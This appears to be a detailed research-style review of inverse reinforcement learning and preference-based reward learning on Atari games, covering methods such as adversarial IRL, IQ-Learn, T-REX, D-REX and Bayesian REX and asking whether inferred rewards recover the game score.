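Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine developed adversarial IRL in 2017 for simulated robots. It trains two neural networks against each other. One is the policy, which plays the game. The other is the discriminator, which receives a state and an action and outputs the probability that they came from the expert's recordings and not from the policy. Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, adapted the method to games. The discriminator has to calculate its probability with this formula:

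D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / [exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)]

Here π(a | s) is the policy's current probability of taking the action, and f(s, a) is the output of the reward network. Training the discriminator changes only f. The whole procedure repeats three steps:

1. The policy plays for a while and produces a batch of states and actions.
2. The discriminator receives this batch mixed with states and actions from the expert, and training adjusts f until D separates the two sources as well as it can.
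3. A reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy, with f as the reward.

If all goes well, the policy ends up so similar to the expert that the discriminator can do no better than 50%.

In the two-decision game from the theory section, f becomes the logarithm of the expert's probability of taking each action. In state A the expert shoots 73% of the time and waits 27% of the time. Suppose the policy currently does each half the time, and the discriminator receives 100 samples from the expert and 100 from the policy. Then 73 of the 123 shots are the expert's, so the best value of D for a shot is 73/123, or 59%. The formula for D gives 59% when exp(f) is 0.73. The same calculation for waiting gives an exp(f) of 0.27, so f is about −0.3 for shooting and −1.3 for waiting.

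The policy now earns 1 more for shooting than for waiting, so it learns to shoot more often. When it also reaches 73%, a shot is equally likely to have come from either source and D is 50% for everything. (For the policy to stop at 73%, the reinforcement learning step has to favour some randomness. A policy that only maximised f would shoot every time.)

### Why the result is not the score

In this example, exp(f) equaled the expert's probability of each action, whatever the policy was doing. That holds in general when the discriminator is optimal, so f is the logarithm of the expert's action probability. Tucker and colleagues note that f is also the advantage function of the best policy. An action's advantage is its Q-value minus the value of the state, so it measures how good the action is compared with the alternatives.

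This is the logarithm of a perfect clone's output, which is enough for good play in the same game but contains no point values (see the theory section). In the two-decision game, collecting the prize scores 30 points but gets an f of about −0.05, because the expert almost always collects it. Skipping the prize gets an f of about −3.05, and the 30 points appear only in this penalty.

The mismatch is easier to see in *Space Invaders*. If the player's action makes no difference at the step when a shot hits an invader, a Boltzmann-rational expert picks uniformly at random among the 18 actions. So f is log(1/18), or about −2.9, for every action, whether the invader is worth 5 points or 30. The score function is non-zero at this step, but the inferred reward responds earlier, when the player could still have chosen not to fire.

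One possible remedy is to give the reward network only the screen, not the action. The network then can't just reproduce the expert's action probabilities, and the reward has the restricted form that some identifiability theorems require. Tucker and colleagues tried the network with and without the action in one of their two games and found little difference in how well the resulting agent played.

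### First attempts on video games

Reinforcement learning agents that received the score already beat people at about 70% of Atari games, while no IRL method had reached human level at any. This gap motivated the 2018 experiments by Tucker and colleagues, who attributed much of it to the size of the input. The standard Atari input has 28,224 numbers, while even the simulated humanoid, a challenging robot-control task, has only 376.

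The demonstrations were eight trajectories from an expert trained on the real reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) had to learn a reward function and a policy from those eight trajectories. The first version changed the algorithm only as needed to handle image inputs and button presses, mainly by replacing its networks with convolutional ones, which suit images. It never did better than random play in Atari games.

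Three further changes helped:

- **More samples for the discriminator.** The original method trained the discriminator on the policy's latest 1,024 steps. The new version pooled several such batches.
- **Rewards on a fixed scale.** The reward network keeps changing, but reinforcement learning algorithms generally assume that the reward stays the same. Tucker and colleagues therefore rescaled its output after each round to a constant mean and spread.
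- **A compressed picture.** They trained another network, an autoencoder, to squeeze each frame into a short list of numbers and reconstruct the frame from it. The reward network received the short list, while the policy still received the full picture.

The easier test was *Catcher*, a simple non-Atari game made for research. The player moves a paddle under falling blocks and gets +1 for each block caught and −1 for each that reaches the ground. The best versions played about as well as the expert, though results varied a lot between runs. Enlarging the discriminator's batch made the most difference. Using the compressed picture made none, perhaps because *Catcher* already looks simple.

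The Atari test was *Enduro*, a racing game in which the scenery and the cars change colour as the day passes. The expert scored over 400. The unmodified method scored zero, like random play, and the improved versions scored some points but far fewer than the expert. Their cars accelerated and stayed on the road but kept hitting other cars.

This is thin evidence that the approach can learn suitable rewards for video games, though Tucker and colleagues take it as a sign that it can. An expert driver holds down the accelerator nearly all the time, so a reward for pressing that button would fit most of the recording. An agent trained on that reward would also earn some points, since a fast car passes others. An agent rewarded for overtaking, which is what the game scores, should also learn to avoid crashes, at least if it trains for long enough. But we can't tell from the trained agent's true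 score which of these rewards was inferred. In *Catcher*, where the only rewards are +1 and −1, it would have been easy to compare the inferred reward with the real one, but Tucker and colleagues evaluated only the agent's play.

#### What went wrong

Overfitting is the best-documented cause. If the discriminator memorises the eight trajectories, it can recognise the expert without having learned anything general about expert play, and the reward it gives the policy is then nearly useless. To check for this, Tucker and colleagues fed it new trajectories from the same expert. A good discriminator would misclassify about half of these by the end of training, and a higher rate means it has memorised the originals. Larger batches lowered the rate sharply in both games. In *Enduro*, a discriminator given the compressed picture in batches of 1,024 frames overfitted less than one given the raw picture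 in batches of more than 16,000. But the larger batch improved play more than the compression did, so overfitting can't be the whole explanation.

The autoencoder also had trouble with small objects. A standard autoencoder is trained to get most of the pixels right, and a ball covers very few of them. In *Pong*, a table-tennis game, the ball sometimes almost vanished from the reconstructed picture. Losing the ball is especially harmful when inferring a score, because in many Atari games points are scored when small objects touch. These games draw everything in a few flat colours, so the network was changed to assign each pixel to one of a small number of colour classes instead of predicting its brightness. This made the ball much sharper.

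Tucker and colleagues suggest that abrupt changes in reward and in expert play also make games difficult, though they did not measure how much either contributed. Robot tasks usually have smooth rewards, such as the distance to a goal, so a slightly wrong reward network still steers the policy toward better behavior. A shooting game, by contrast, gives points for a hit and none for a shot that misses by one pixel. In play, an expert might dodge an obstacle by swerving left or right. A network that does not clearly distinguish the two gives them similar rewards, which can produce an agent that hesitates in the middle and crashes.

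The fixed scale for rewards may also cause a problem. Tucker and colleagues relied on the rule that adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but that rule fails when the player's actions affect how long the game lasts. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for a rare event and 0 otherwise, and the average is 0.05 per step. Shifting the average to zero gives every uneventful step a reward of -0.05, so an agent that expects few more events would do better to end the game early.

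#### A classifier trained once

According to Tucker and colleagues, the only earlier attempt to apply IRL to video games was Eiji Uchibe's *Model-free deep inverse reinforcement learning by logistic regression* (2018). Uchibe's method trains a classifier to distinguish an expert's transitions (pairs of consecutive states) from a non-expert's. The classifier's output then serves as the reward for training an agent. Because this reward stays fixed while the agent learns, the method avoids the instability of training two networks against each other.

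The agents rarely outplayed behaviour cloning. A plausible reason is that the classifier learns only from the initial recordings of expert and non-expert play. When the new agent reaches situations that appear in neither set, the classifier's output may be too high, and no further training corrects it. Adversarial IRL does correct such errors, because it keeps training the discriminator on the policy's latest games as examples of non-expert play.

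### Learning the Q-values first

Adversarial methods mostly repeat a loop of changing the reward, retraining the policy and comparing it with the expert. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, blame this loop for the heavy computation and instability of much of the field.

A shorter method uses the formulas from the theory section. Choice probabilities depend on Q-values, so a network can learn Q-values directly from the expert's choices, without a reward function. The inverse Bellman equation then converts the Q-values into rewards by subtraction, so the same network both predicts the player's moves and yields the reward.

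*IQ-Learn* (2021) made this work for deep networks. It uses "soft" Q-values, which account for randomness in the player's own future actions, and proves that for a fixed policy, soft Q-functions and reward functions correspond one-to-one. Searching through Q-functions is therefore as general as searching through reward functions, and it requires one network instead of two competing ones.

The one-to-one match doesn't remove the ambiguity in the recordings. In the two-decision game, a network whose Q-values for both actions in state B are 20 points too low still predicts every move perfectly. Subtraction then gives the shaped rewards from the theory section instead of the score. Something other than the player's choices has to determine which Q-function the network learns.

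Chen and colleagues' method has a separate stage for this decision. It first learns how Q-values change with the action, then estimates an offset for each state, and then calculates the reward. In tests on mazes and simulated robots, it ran two to three times as fast as the fastest competing methods and recovered rewards at least as well. It can't be applied to Atari as it stands, because its first stage needs continuous actions and Atari's are discrete.

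#### Keeping the uncertainty

Q-based variational IRL, the method of Bajgar and colleagues, is the most recent one with Atari results, and it treats the ambiguity differently. It is Bayesian, which means that it starts with a prior (a probability for every possible reward function before any data) and ends with a posterior (the updated probabilities). Earlier Bayesian methods could handle only small problems. This one works from raw pixels, as follows:

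1. A network receives a state and an action and outputs a mean and a spread for the Q-value. It also outputs a list of numbers, and comparing these lists gives the correlation between any two Q-values.
2. The Boltzmann formula, averaged over that uncertainty, gives the probability of each move in the recordings.
3. The inverse Bellman equation turns the distribution over Q-values into a distribution over rewards. The maximum in the equation has no exact solution here, so the method uses an approximation.
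4. Training makes the recorded moves more probable while penalising reward distributions that stray far from the prior.

The correlations matter because the recordings don't determine one number per state, an amount that could be added to the value of every action in that state. A method that tracked each action's value separately could not represent "collecting is 30 better than skipping, but both might be 20 higher".

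In the two-decision game, suppose an ideal version had unlimited recordings and a prior that treated the four rewards as independent, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 20 points. Its posterior means would be 5 for shooting, −5 for waiting, 15 for collecting and −15 for skipping. These are the same wrong values that came from requiring the rewards in each state to average zero. But the posterior would also have a standard deviation of about 14 points for each reward, which more recordings would not reduce. The true value of 30 for collecting is only about one standard deviation from the estimate of 15, so the posterior is imprecise but consistent with the true value.

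Bajgar and colleagues checked this property in 100 random grid worlds of 64 squares, using five short demonstrations in each. The 90% intervals contained the true reward 90% of the time, compared with 52% for those from AVRIL, an earlier Bayesian method by Alex Chan and Mihaela van der Schaar. The conditions were ideal, since the simulated player followed the assumed model and the true rewards came from a bell curve, which was also the shape of the prior. An agent trained on the average inferred reward achieved 71% of the possible improvement over random play.

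#### The Atari results

The Atari test used *Pong* and *Space Invaders*, with 20 demonstrations of each. The table shows the resulting agents' average return, with standard errors, and a measure of how well each method predicted the expert's moves in recordings it had not trained on. Higher is better in every column.

| Method | *Pong*: return | *Pong*: prediction | *Space Invaders*: return | *Space Invaders*: prediction |
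| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour cloning | 19.1 ± 0.8 | −14.8 | 597 ± 48 | −18.7 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 ± 9.7 | −8.8 | 658 ± 34 | −18.6 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 ± 0.2 | −12.4 | 740 ± 31 | −9.0 |
| Q-based variational IRL | 19.7 ± 0.6 | −2.1 | 701 ± 42 | −5.2 |

*Pong* is a poor test of the differences between methods because the highest possible score is 21 and the clone was already close to it. *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues, 2019) left the game out of its tests for the same reason.

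*Space Invaders* is more informative. IQ-Learn beat the clone by 143 points, about 2.5 standard errors of the difference. The newer method beat the clone by 104 points, about 1.6 standard errors, and trailed IQ-Learn by 39. Both of those differences could easily be luck. These results give some support to jacob_cannell's prediction that an agent trained by IRL would outplay a clone, but the gap is much smaller than the dramatic one he expected.

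The prediction columns show the average logarithm of the probability that each method gave to the expert's actual moves. Their size suggests that they are averages over single moves. If so, they are poor, since guessing evenly among 18 actions would give −2.9, better than every method in *Space Invaders*. The logarithm is very negative when a probability is close to zero, so a clone can predict most moves correctly and still get −18.7 if it gives almost no probability to the expert's move when it is wrong. Much of the newer method's advantage probably comes from being less certain, which is what it was designed for. But it also means that these 20 recordings left the probabilities of individual moves very uncertain, so any rewards calculated from them would be very uncertain too.

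The expert was a program trained by reinforcement learning that chose its moves by the Boltzmann formula. The inference method assumes that experts choose this way, so systematic human mistakes could not distort the result. The *Atari-HEAD* players would violate this assumption in several ways, for example because they take time to react.

Neither column measures how well the inferred reward agrees with the score. Bajgar and colleagues compared their intervals with the true rewards in the grid worlds, but for the Atari games they compared only returns and predicted moves. That was enough for their stated aim of showing that the method scales to raw pixels. The table doesn't show whether the inferred reward for hitting an invader rises with the invader's row, or whether the intervals contain the real point values.

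Those intervals would also need care, because the same recordings would give wider or narrower intervals depending on how much weight the prior gets against the data. In a grid world, Bayes' theorem fixes that weight. With pictures, the method can't evaluate the prior over every possible screen, so it uses a sample of transitions and the researcher sets the weight. The network also learns only about screens like those in its training data, so Bajgar and colleagues recommend adding games played by other policies.

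They also tested a method for choosing new demonstrations. It picks a starting state from which the expert's next few moves should be most informative, and the expert plays on from there. In the lunar landing game, learning was faster with these starting states than with random ones. An Atari emulator can save and reload any position, so a researcher could ask a person to play ten seconds from a chosen moment. That would help with rare situations, such as the approach of a bonus saucer, but would not by itself determine the free number in each state.

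### Human recordings

In his reply to P., Lawrence Chan recommended the two collections of human play and linked two papers he had found with a quick search. He described them as analysing variants of IRL on *Atari-HEAD*, but neither paper infers a reward.

In the earlier study, Nikulin and colleagues trained agents on the real game score and added a network layer that maps which parts of the picture influence each decision. They then compared these maps with where the players in *Atari-HEAD* had looked, and the maps matched human gaze significantly better than chance. The agents didn't learn from the players' moves, and the score wasn't hidden, since it was the training signal.

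The other paper, *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games* (Kanervisto, Pussinen and Hautamäki, 2020), applies behaviour cloning to human play from *Atari-HEAD* and the Atari Grand Challenge recordings, but its model only predicts the player's action from the screen. The paper evaluates the clone by its score, on a scale where random play is 0% and the average of the top 5% of Grand Challenge games is 100%.

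The clones did badly. They stayed under 5% in *Ms. Pac-Man*, fell below random play in *Video Pinball*, and passed 20% in *Q\*bert*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Space Invaders*. jacob_cannell had expected a clone to level off at human performance, but these stopped far short of good human play. Part of the reason may be that the network received a single picture, made by merging two neighbouring frames, so it had little information about movement. Kanervisto and colleagues deliberately left out longer histories because a clone can pick up misleading cues from them. In their example, from the shooting game *Doom*, firing a certain gun leaves a blue flash on the screen for a while. The clone learns to fire when it sees the flash, even though the flash is only a result of firing.

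A discriminator could make the same kind of error. It can use any difference between the expert's frames and the policy's to tell them apart, including the score digits, which are usually higher in an expert's games.

Their results are also a reason not to judge a method by how well it predicts moves. The clones' prediction error on the training data kept falling throughout training, but their scores hardly improved after the first 10 to 50% of it. Outplaying a clone is therefore a weak test of a method that learns from human recordings, because an IRL agent could pass it easily and still play much worse than the people it learned from.

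#### Inference with gaze and rankings

Saran and Short (2020) ran an IRL method on *Atari-HEAD* in *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, a study Chan's reply didn't mention. They inferred reward functions for all 20 games from the four players' recordings, using T-REX (Brown and Goo, 2019), which learns a reward function from demonstrations ranked from worst to best.

The method adds a penalty to the reward network's training loss when the network shows little activity at a place where the player's gaze rested. Using other parts of the picture as well is not penalized, since people can keep track of things they aren't looking at. The penalty addresses the lost-ball problem of the earlier experiments, because a player's eyes follow the ball even though it covers only a few pixels. The network needs the gaze data only during training.

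Saran and Short then trained an agent on each inferred reward and compared the agents' true scores. With all 300 minutes of play per game, adding gaze improved on plain T-REX in 15 of the 20 games. The average improvement was 374%, with a standard error of 207, so a few games with very large gains account for much of it. In *Breakout* the best agent averaged 438 points, almost the same as the four people's average in their 15-minute trials. In *Space Invaders* the best agent averaged 1,564, less than half the people's 3,527. In *Seaquest* the best result was 759, while DQN trained on the real score reached 5,861.

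So a reward function inferred partly from human play can train a good Atari agent, at least in some games. But the clips were ranked by the game's own points, either those earned within the clip or the total for the game it came from. The rankings gave the network information about which stretches of play had scored more, which the proposed experiment withholds. Saran and Short also tuned the strength of the gaze penalty by trying nine values for T-REX. In a blind test, a researcher would have to choose that strength without seeing any scores.

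The same study also tested a method for footage without button presses. The method first learns from its own play which action leads from one frame to the next, then fills in the missing actions in the human recordings and clones them. In up to seven of the 20 games, it couldn't learn to infer the actions accurately, and the clone scored zero. Trying all 18 actions in the emulator, as suggested earlier, would avoid this failure when the researcher can restore the exact state.

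#### How little there is

As of late 2026, no one appears to have published an experiment that applies IRL to recordings of people playing Atari, with the score withheld, and compares the inferred reward with the score function. Whether this method would recover the score is therefore untested.

The most closely related work that used no rankings is probably *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube videos* (2018), by Yusuf Aytar and colleagues. They took videos of skilled players in three Atari games where points are rare and hard to find, and rewarded an agent for reaching checkpoints from a video in order. Tucker and colleagues report that the agent outperformed the average human in all three games. But the reward is for following one person's route, so the agent earns the same for reaching a checkpoint whether the player stopped there to collect a treasure or to wait for an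 enemy to pass. Saran and Short point out that the approach depends on the demonstration being good, because the agent aims to reproduce it exactly.

A shortage of recordings can't explain the gap. *Atari-HEAD* alone has over 330,000 frames of *Space Invaders*, one of the two games the newest methods already run on, and it stores the rewards separately from the frames.

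## Experiment: adding rankings and comparisons

A person who can't play a game well can often tell which of two recordings shows better play. Since 2017, researchers have used such judgements to train reward models for Atari games. The resulting agents often play much better than agents that learn from demonstrations alone. However, the judgements add information about the goal that the recorded play may not contain, and in most of these experiments researchers generated them from the hidden score.

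### From pairs of clips to a reward

The reward model is a neural network that receives a screen, usually as the last four frames, and outputs one number. Researchers train it on pairs of clips (short stretches of recorded play), with a label on each pair for the better clip. Training repeats three steps:

1. The network gives a reward to every step of both clips, and the program adds up the rewards in each clip to get two sums, S₁ and S₂.
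2. The program turns the two sums into a probability that clip 2 is better: P = exp(S₂) / [exp(S₁) + exp(S₂)].
3. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that this formula gives to the clip with the "better" label. Training adjusts the network to make the loss smaller.

If the sums are 4 for clip 1 and 6 for clip 2, the probability that clip 2 is better is 0.88. If the label is clip 2, the loss is 0.13 and the network changes little. If the label is clip 1, the loss is 2.13 and training pushes the sums about seven times as hard in the other direction.

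This is the same Boltzmann formula, with a judge choosing between clips instead of a player choosing between actions. To predict the judge's choice, the method needs only the rewards inside the two clips, not the Q-values needed to predict a player's move, which depend on everything that could happen later. It can therefore learn a reward function without repeatedly solving the game.

Comparing clips can also distinguish score functions that recordings of play cannot. In the two-decision game, recordings could not separate the true score function, which gives 10 points for shooting and 30 for collecting, from a shaped version that gives 30 and 10. A judge who goes by the points in each clip prefers the collection to the shot, and this one comparison rules out the shaped version. Ranking whole games would not rule it out, because their totals are the same under both functions.

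A judge who compares outcomes also avoids the player's mistake in the hard-target game, which was to underrate the chance of a hit. The judge sees a 100-point hit next to a 10-point hit and prefers the first.

But the label gives only the order of the two clips. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, point out that 10 points against 11 produces the same label as 10 against 100. To learn the value of the hard target, the model needs pairs such as one hard hit against nine safe ones (100 points to 90) and one hard hit against eleven safe ones (100 to 110). Clips of a second or two rarely contain that many hits. If a judge's errors followed the formula, their frequency would also reveal the size of the difference, but the standard simulated judge never errs.

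### Comparisons without demonstrations

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method to Atari, in an experiment without demonstrations. An untrained agent starts to play, judges compare clips of its play, and the reward model learns from their answers. The agent trains on the predicted rewards while the judges compare newer clips. The agent receives no signal when a life or a game ends, since that would reveal part of the goal.

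The human judges were contractors who had read one or two sentences about each game. They made 5,500 comparisons per game, each taking three to five seconds. The researchers compared the human judges with a simulated judge that always preferred the clip with more points.

In *Beam Rider* and *Pong*, agents trained on 3,300 simulated comparisons matched or came close to agents trained on the real score. In *Space Invaders* and *Breakout*, they improved substantially but never reached that level. Human comparisons worked about as well as the same number of simulated ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated ones. In *Q\*bert*, agents trained on human comparisons failed to get past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

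In *Enduro*, by contrast, the agent trained on the contractors' preferences outscored one that the same algorithm had trained on the real score. The contractors tended to prefer any progress towards passing a car. This helps an agent learn to drive, but the inferred reward includes credit that the game doesn't give, because a judge who values a promising position in effect adds a potential to the score.

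Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In *Pong*, the reward model sometimes learned only part of the score rule from these early clips. The resulting agent avoided losing points but never tried to win any, so the same rally repeated endlessly.

### Twelve ranked recordings

T-REX, the method that Saran and Short combined with gaze data, needs no judge during training because it learns from one ranking of finished recordings. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) tested it on eight Atari games in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. For each game, they saved copies of a PPO agent as it learned from the real score, and recorded 12 complete playthroughs of varying quality. They then ranked the 12 by real score, which gives 66 pairs.

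To get more training examples, T-REX cuts the recordings into clips and forms 6,000 pairs from them. The clip from the higher-ranked recording counts as better, even if nothing happens in it. That clip also never starts earlier in the game than the other one. This restriction on start times improved results, but Brown and colleagues note that it favours rewards that rise as the game progresses. The network may therefore learn to reward signs of progress, such as missing bricks in *Breakout*, instead of the events that earn points.

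A new PPO agent then trains on the learned reward for 50 million frames. The table shows its average true score, along with results from two imitation methods, BCO and GAIL. BCO is a form of behaviour cloning that first infers the missing button presses. GAIL is an adversarial method similar to the one in the previous section. The columns for workers' rankings come from a later test in the same paper.

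| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, workers' ranking | Workers' accuracy | BCO | GAIL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Beam Rider* | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% | 568 | 356 |
| *Breakout* | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% | 13 | 0.3 |
| *Enduro* | 84 | 587 | 0.03 | 59% | 8 | 0.3 |
| *Hero* | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 | 78% | 2,167 | 0 |
| *Pong* | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% | −21 | −21 |
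| *Q\*bert* | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% | 150 | 0 |
| *Seaquest* | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| *Space Invaders* | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% | 88 | 370 |

With the true ranking, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled that demonstration's score in four. BCO scored below the average demonstration in every game. GAIL beat the average only in *Space Invaders*, although it received button presses and ten recordings from the agent that produced the best demonstration.

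The same paper applies T-REX to human play from the Atari Grand Challenge dataset, again with 12 recordings per game. The agent beat the best of these novices in three of five games: *Space Invaders* (1,092 points to 470), *Q\*bert* (6,869 to 875) and *Video Pinball* (20,000 to 4,210). It lost in *Ms. Pac-Man* (551 to 1,360) and scored 0 in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Brown and colleagues attribute the failures to mazes and the need to balance several objectives.

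They also compared the learned reward with the score by adding up each over recordings, some of them much better than the demonstrations. Their plots show a strong correlation in *Beam Rider*, *Breakout*, *Enduro*, *Seaquest* and *Space Invaders*, and a weaker one in *Pong*, *Q\*bert* and *Hero*. They give no coefficients. The *Q\*bert* agent still scored highly because it found that it could earn points repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge, a trick no demonstration had shown.

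### Who supplied the ranking

These T-REX tests ranked both the programs' and the people's recordings by game score, so the score was hidden from the network's screen input but still determined its training labels. Twelve recordings can be ranked in about 479 million ways, so the order contains at most 29 bits of information. That is too little to specify a list of point values, but enough to rule out some of the wrong answers that play alone allows, such as a reward of zero for everything or a player who is trying to lose.

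The researchers also used the score to choose data and results. For the human tests, they sorted the recordings by score, dropped those with duplicate scores and selected 12 from the rest. In all of these tests, they trained three agents and reported the one with the best average true score, which nobody could do in a blind test.

To see how much depends on an accurate ranking, Brown and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare the programs' recordings. The workers read a short description of the game's goal and watched two videos side by side. The researchers labeled each pair by majority vote among six answers, and dropped ties and pairs where most workers were unsure. The remaining labels agreed with the true score 59% to 88% of the time (see table).

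T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. In *Beam Rider*, where the workers ranked only 63% of pairs correctly, it did about as well as with the true ranking. In *Enduro*, where they ranked 59% correctly, it scored almost nothing. So the method can work without exact scores, but here the workers' judgements substituted for them. Those judgements drew on an understanding of the goal that the researchers had partly supplied in the description. A recording of somebody playing doesn't include such judgements.

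Ordering recordings by time comes closer to using play alone. If a player is improving, later games should be better than earlier ones, so nobody has to judge them. Brown and colleagues tried this only with simulated robots. One was Hopper, a one-legged robot. In the set of Hopper recordings that was easiest to beat, the robot travelled 3.7 units in the best demonstration. The trained agent travelled 15.1 units with the true ranking and 10.7 with the time order. Results for a two-legged robot were similar under both rankings. For a four-legged robot, T-REX did badly with either ranking when given better demonstrations.

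Time order might suit recordings of beginners, since Tsividis and colleagues found that people improve greatly within 15 minutes of starting a new Atari game. It would require the whole session, including the bad early games. However, a person also changes in ways unrelated to points, such as getting tired or trying something new, and the reward model would treat these changes as improvements too.

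### Rankings from added noise

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduced D-REX, a method that produces a ranking from unranked play. D-REX trains a clone of the demonstrator, then has it play 20 games at each of five noise levels, ε, from 0.02 to 1. At each step, the clone takes a random action with probability ε instead of its own choice. D-REX assumes that play with less noise is better, and trains the T-REX reward model on the resulting pairs.

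The network learns to reward events that happen often in the clone's games and rarely in the noisy ones, and it can ignore events that happen equally often at every noise level. The clone has to learn from the demonstrator's button presses, which T-REX discards.

The paper also proves that, when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, knowing the ranking of all policies never leaves more possible reward functions than knowing only the best policy. Under further simplifying assumptions, each random comparison halves the set of wrong reward functions that remain, so seven comparisons would remove about 99% of the set. However, pairs made by adding noise to one clone are far from random, and the proof assumes that the comparison labels are correct.

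The demonstrations were ten episodes of each game, played by a partly trained PPO agent. The table compares D-REX with the clone and with a control from the same researchers, an agent that receives a reward of 1 for every step it stays in the game.

| Game | Best demonstration | Clone | D-REX | Reward of 1 per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Beam Rider* | 2,216 | 1,269 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
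| *Breakout* | 59 | 30 | 95 | 69 |
| *Enduro* | 134 | 83 | 248 | 0 |
| *Pong* | 14 | 9 | −10 | −5 |
| *Q\*bert* | 850 | 1,014 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| *Seaquest* | 720 | 530 | 801 | 1 |
| *Space Invaders* | 930 | 427 | 1,123 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in every game except *Pong*. But the agent whose reward contained no information about scoring also did so in *Beam Rider*, *Breakout* and *Q\*bert*. This matters for T-REX too, because both methods map the network's output to between 0 and 1 before training the agent. Every step then earns a positive reward, which acts as a bonus for staying alive.

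The survival agent's scores would have beaten the best T-REX demonstration in five of the seven games the two papers share. They also exceed T-REX's score in *Beam Rider* and its score from human recordings in *Q\*bert*. Outscoring the demonstrations is therefore weak evidence that a method has inferred the score function. *Enduro* and *Seaquest* are better tests because an agent can survive in them indefinitely without doing anything. Both methods beat the demonstrations in these two games.

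With D-REX alone, the agent sometimes sat at the start screen and collected small rewards indefinitely. The researchers therefore added four recordings of doing nothing and ranked them last. They acknowledge that this puts some knowledge of the games into the reward. The assumption that doing nothing is worse than playing is mild for Atari, and a blind experiment could make it openly.

Systematic mistakes by the player cause a more serious problem. In the hard-target game, a clone of the player averages 15.4 points per choice, while random choices average 20 because they try the hard target more often. Adding noise therefore improves the clone's play, and D-REX gets the ranking backwards. Random choices hit the hard target 15% of the time, compared with 8% for the clone, so the 100-point hit looks like a sign of bad play. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects more generally that the assumption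 that noise makes play worse may fail in more complex domains. In the D-REX experiments, noise lowered average scores fairly steadily in all seven Atari games, but the demonstrators were programs trained on the score.

### A distribution over rewards

T-REX and D-REX each return one reward function, even though many would fit 66 comparisons. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) instead produces a distribution over reward functions. Its method, Bayesian REX, first trains a network to reduce each screen to 64 numbers that are useful both for ranking the demonstrations and for other tasks, such as predicting the next screen. The reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, and the distribution covers only the weights.

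This makes the calculation fast. The program adds up the features over each recording once. Testing a new set of weights then takes only a few multiplications. From 66 comparisons, the program draws 100,000 possible reward functions in about five minutes on a laptop. The standard Bayesian form of IRL would need over ten hours of reinforcement learning for each one.

Agents trained on the average of these reward functions beat the best of the 12 T-REX demonstrations in all five games tested. The distribution also shows where evidence is lacking. In *Breakout* the best demonstration scored 32, so the recordings never showed what happens when the ball hits the top rows. A trained agent that averages 401 points had a high predicted return, but the 5th percentile of the distribution was far below zero because the rankings did not rule out that a player should hit only the lower bricks.

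An agent that never acts was another such case. In *Beam Rider*, it stays alive until the emulator stops the game after about 100,000 steps. It scores no points, yet its average predicted return was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four partly trained agents. A researcher would have seen the risk from its 5th percentile, which was −1,557. In *Breakout*, Brown and colleagues added a recording of the 401-point agent, ranked best, and one of an agent that never releases the ball, ranked worst. The predicted return for never releasing the ball fell from 41.2 to −5.0, and the lower bound for the 401-point agent rose well above zero.

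These figures also show why a correlation between total predicted reward and total score is hard to interpret. Across the four partly trained *Beam Rider* agents, average score has a correlation of 0.997 with average game length and 0.998 with average predicted return. A reward that only counted steps would therefore have correlated with score almost as well as the learned reward did.

To remove the effect of length, the researchers recorded human players using four styles of play in *Beam Rider*, each for exactly 1,000 steps. A good player scored 1,092 points and a bad one 396. A third player moved and fired but tried not to hit anything, and scored 176. The fourth sought out enemy bullets and scored 0. The average predicted returns were 12.4, 10.7, 8.4 and 6.6, in the same order as the scores. The reward model therefore responds to more than survival or general activity.

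The sizes of the predicted differences are less accurate. The first 396 points add 4.1 to the predicted return, while the next 696 add only 1.7. In a similar test on *Enduro*, a player who stayed next to the last car and one who rammed other cars both scored 0, but their predicted returns were 190.8 and 148.4. That gap is wider than the predicted gap between a player who scored 177 and one who scored 44. The score function has no penalty for crashing, although such a penalty may help an agent learn to drive.

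### Demonstrations and comparisons together

Ibarz and colleagues combined demonstrations with comparisons during training in nine games. A professional game tester recorded three to nine demonstrations of each game. The agent started by imitating these, and judges then compared 1.7-second clips of its play, as in the earlier experiment by Christiano and colleagues. A full run used 6,800 comparisons. In most runs, a simulated judge made them using the game's true score.

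According to the paper's summary, this approach beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games and was strictly superhuman in two, *Pong* and *Enduro*. The tester was not strong at either game. In *Pong*, the tester lost by an average of 8 points, while the agent won by 19.

An agent that used the same learning algorithm and demonstrations but trained on the real score did better in seven of the nine games. The gap was large in some, such as *Seaquest* (12,400 against 500) and *Breakout* (310 against 85). This isn't quite a fair test, because the agent with the learned reward got feedback from comparisons on less than 1% of its experience. Still, jacob_cannell predicted that IRL would nearly equal training on the real score, and the learned reward often led to much lower scores, even with thousands of answers based on the real score.

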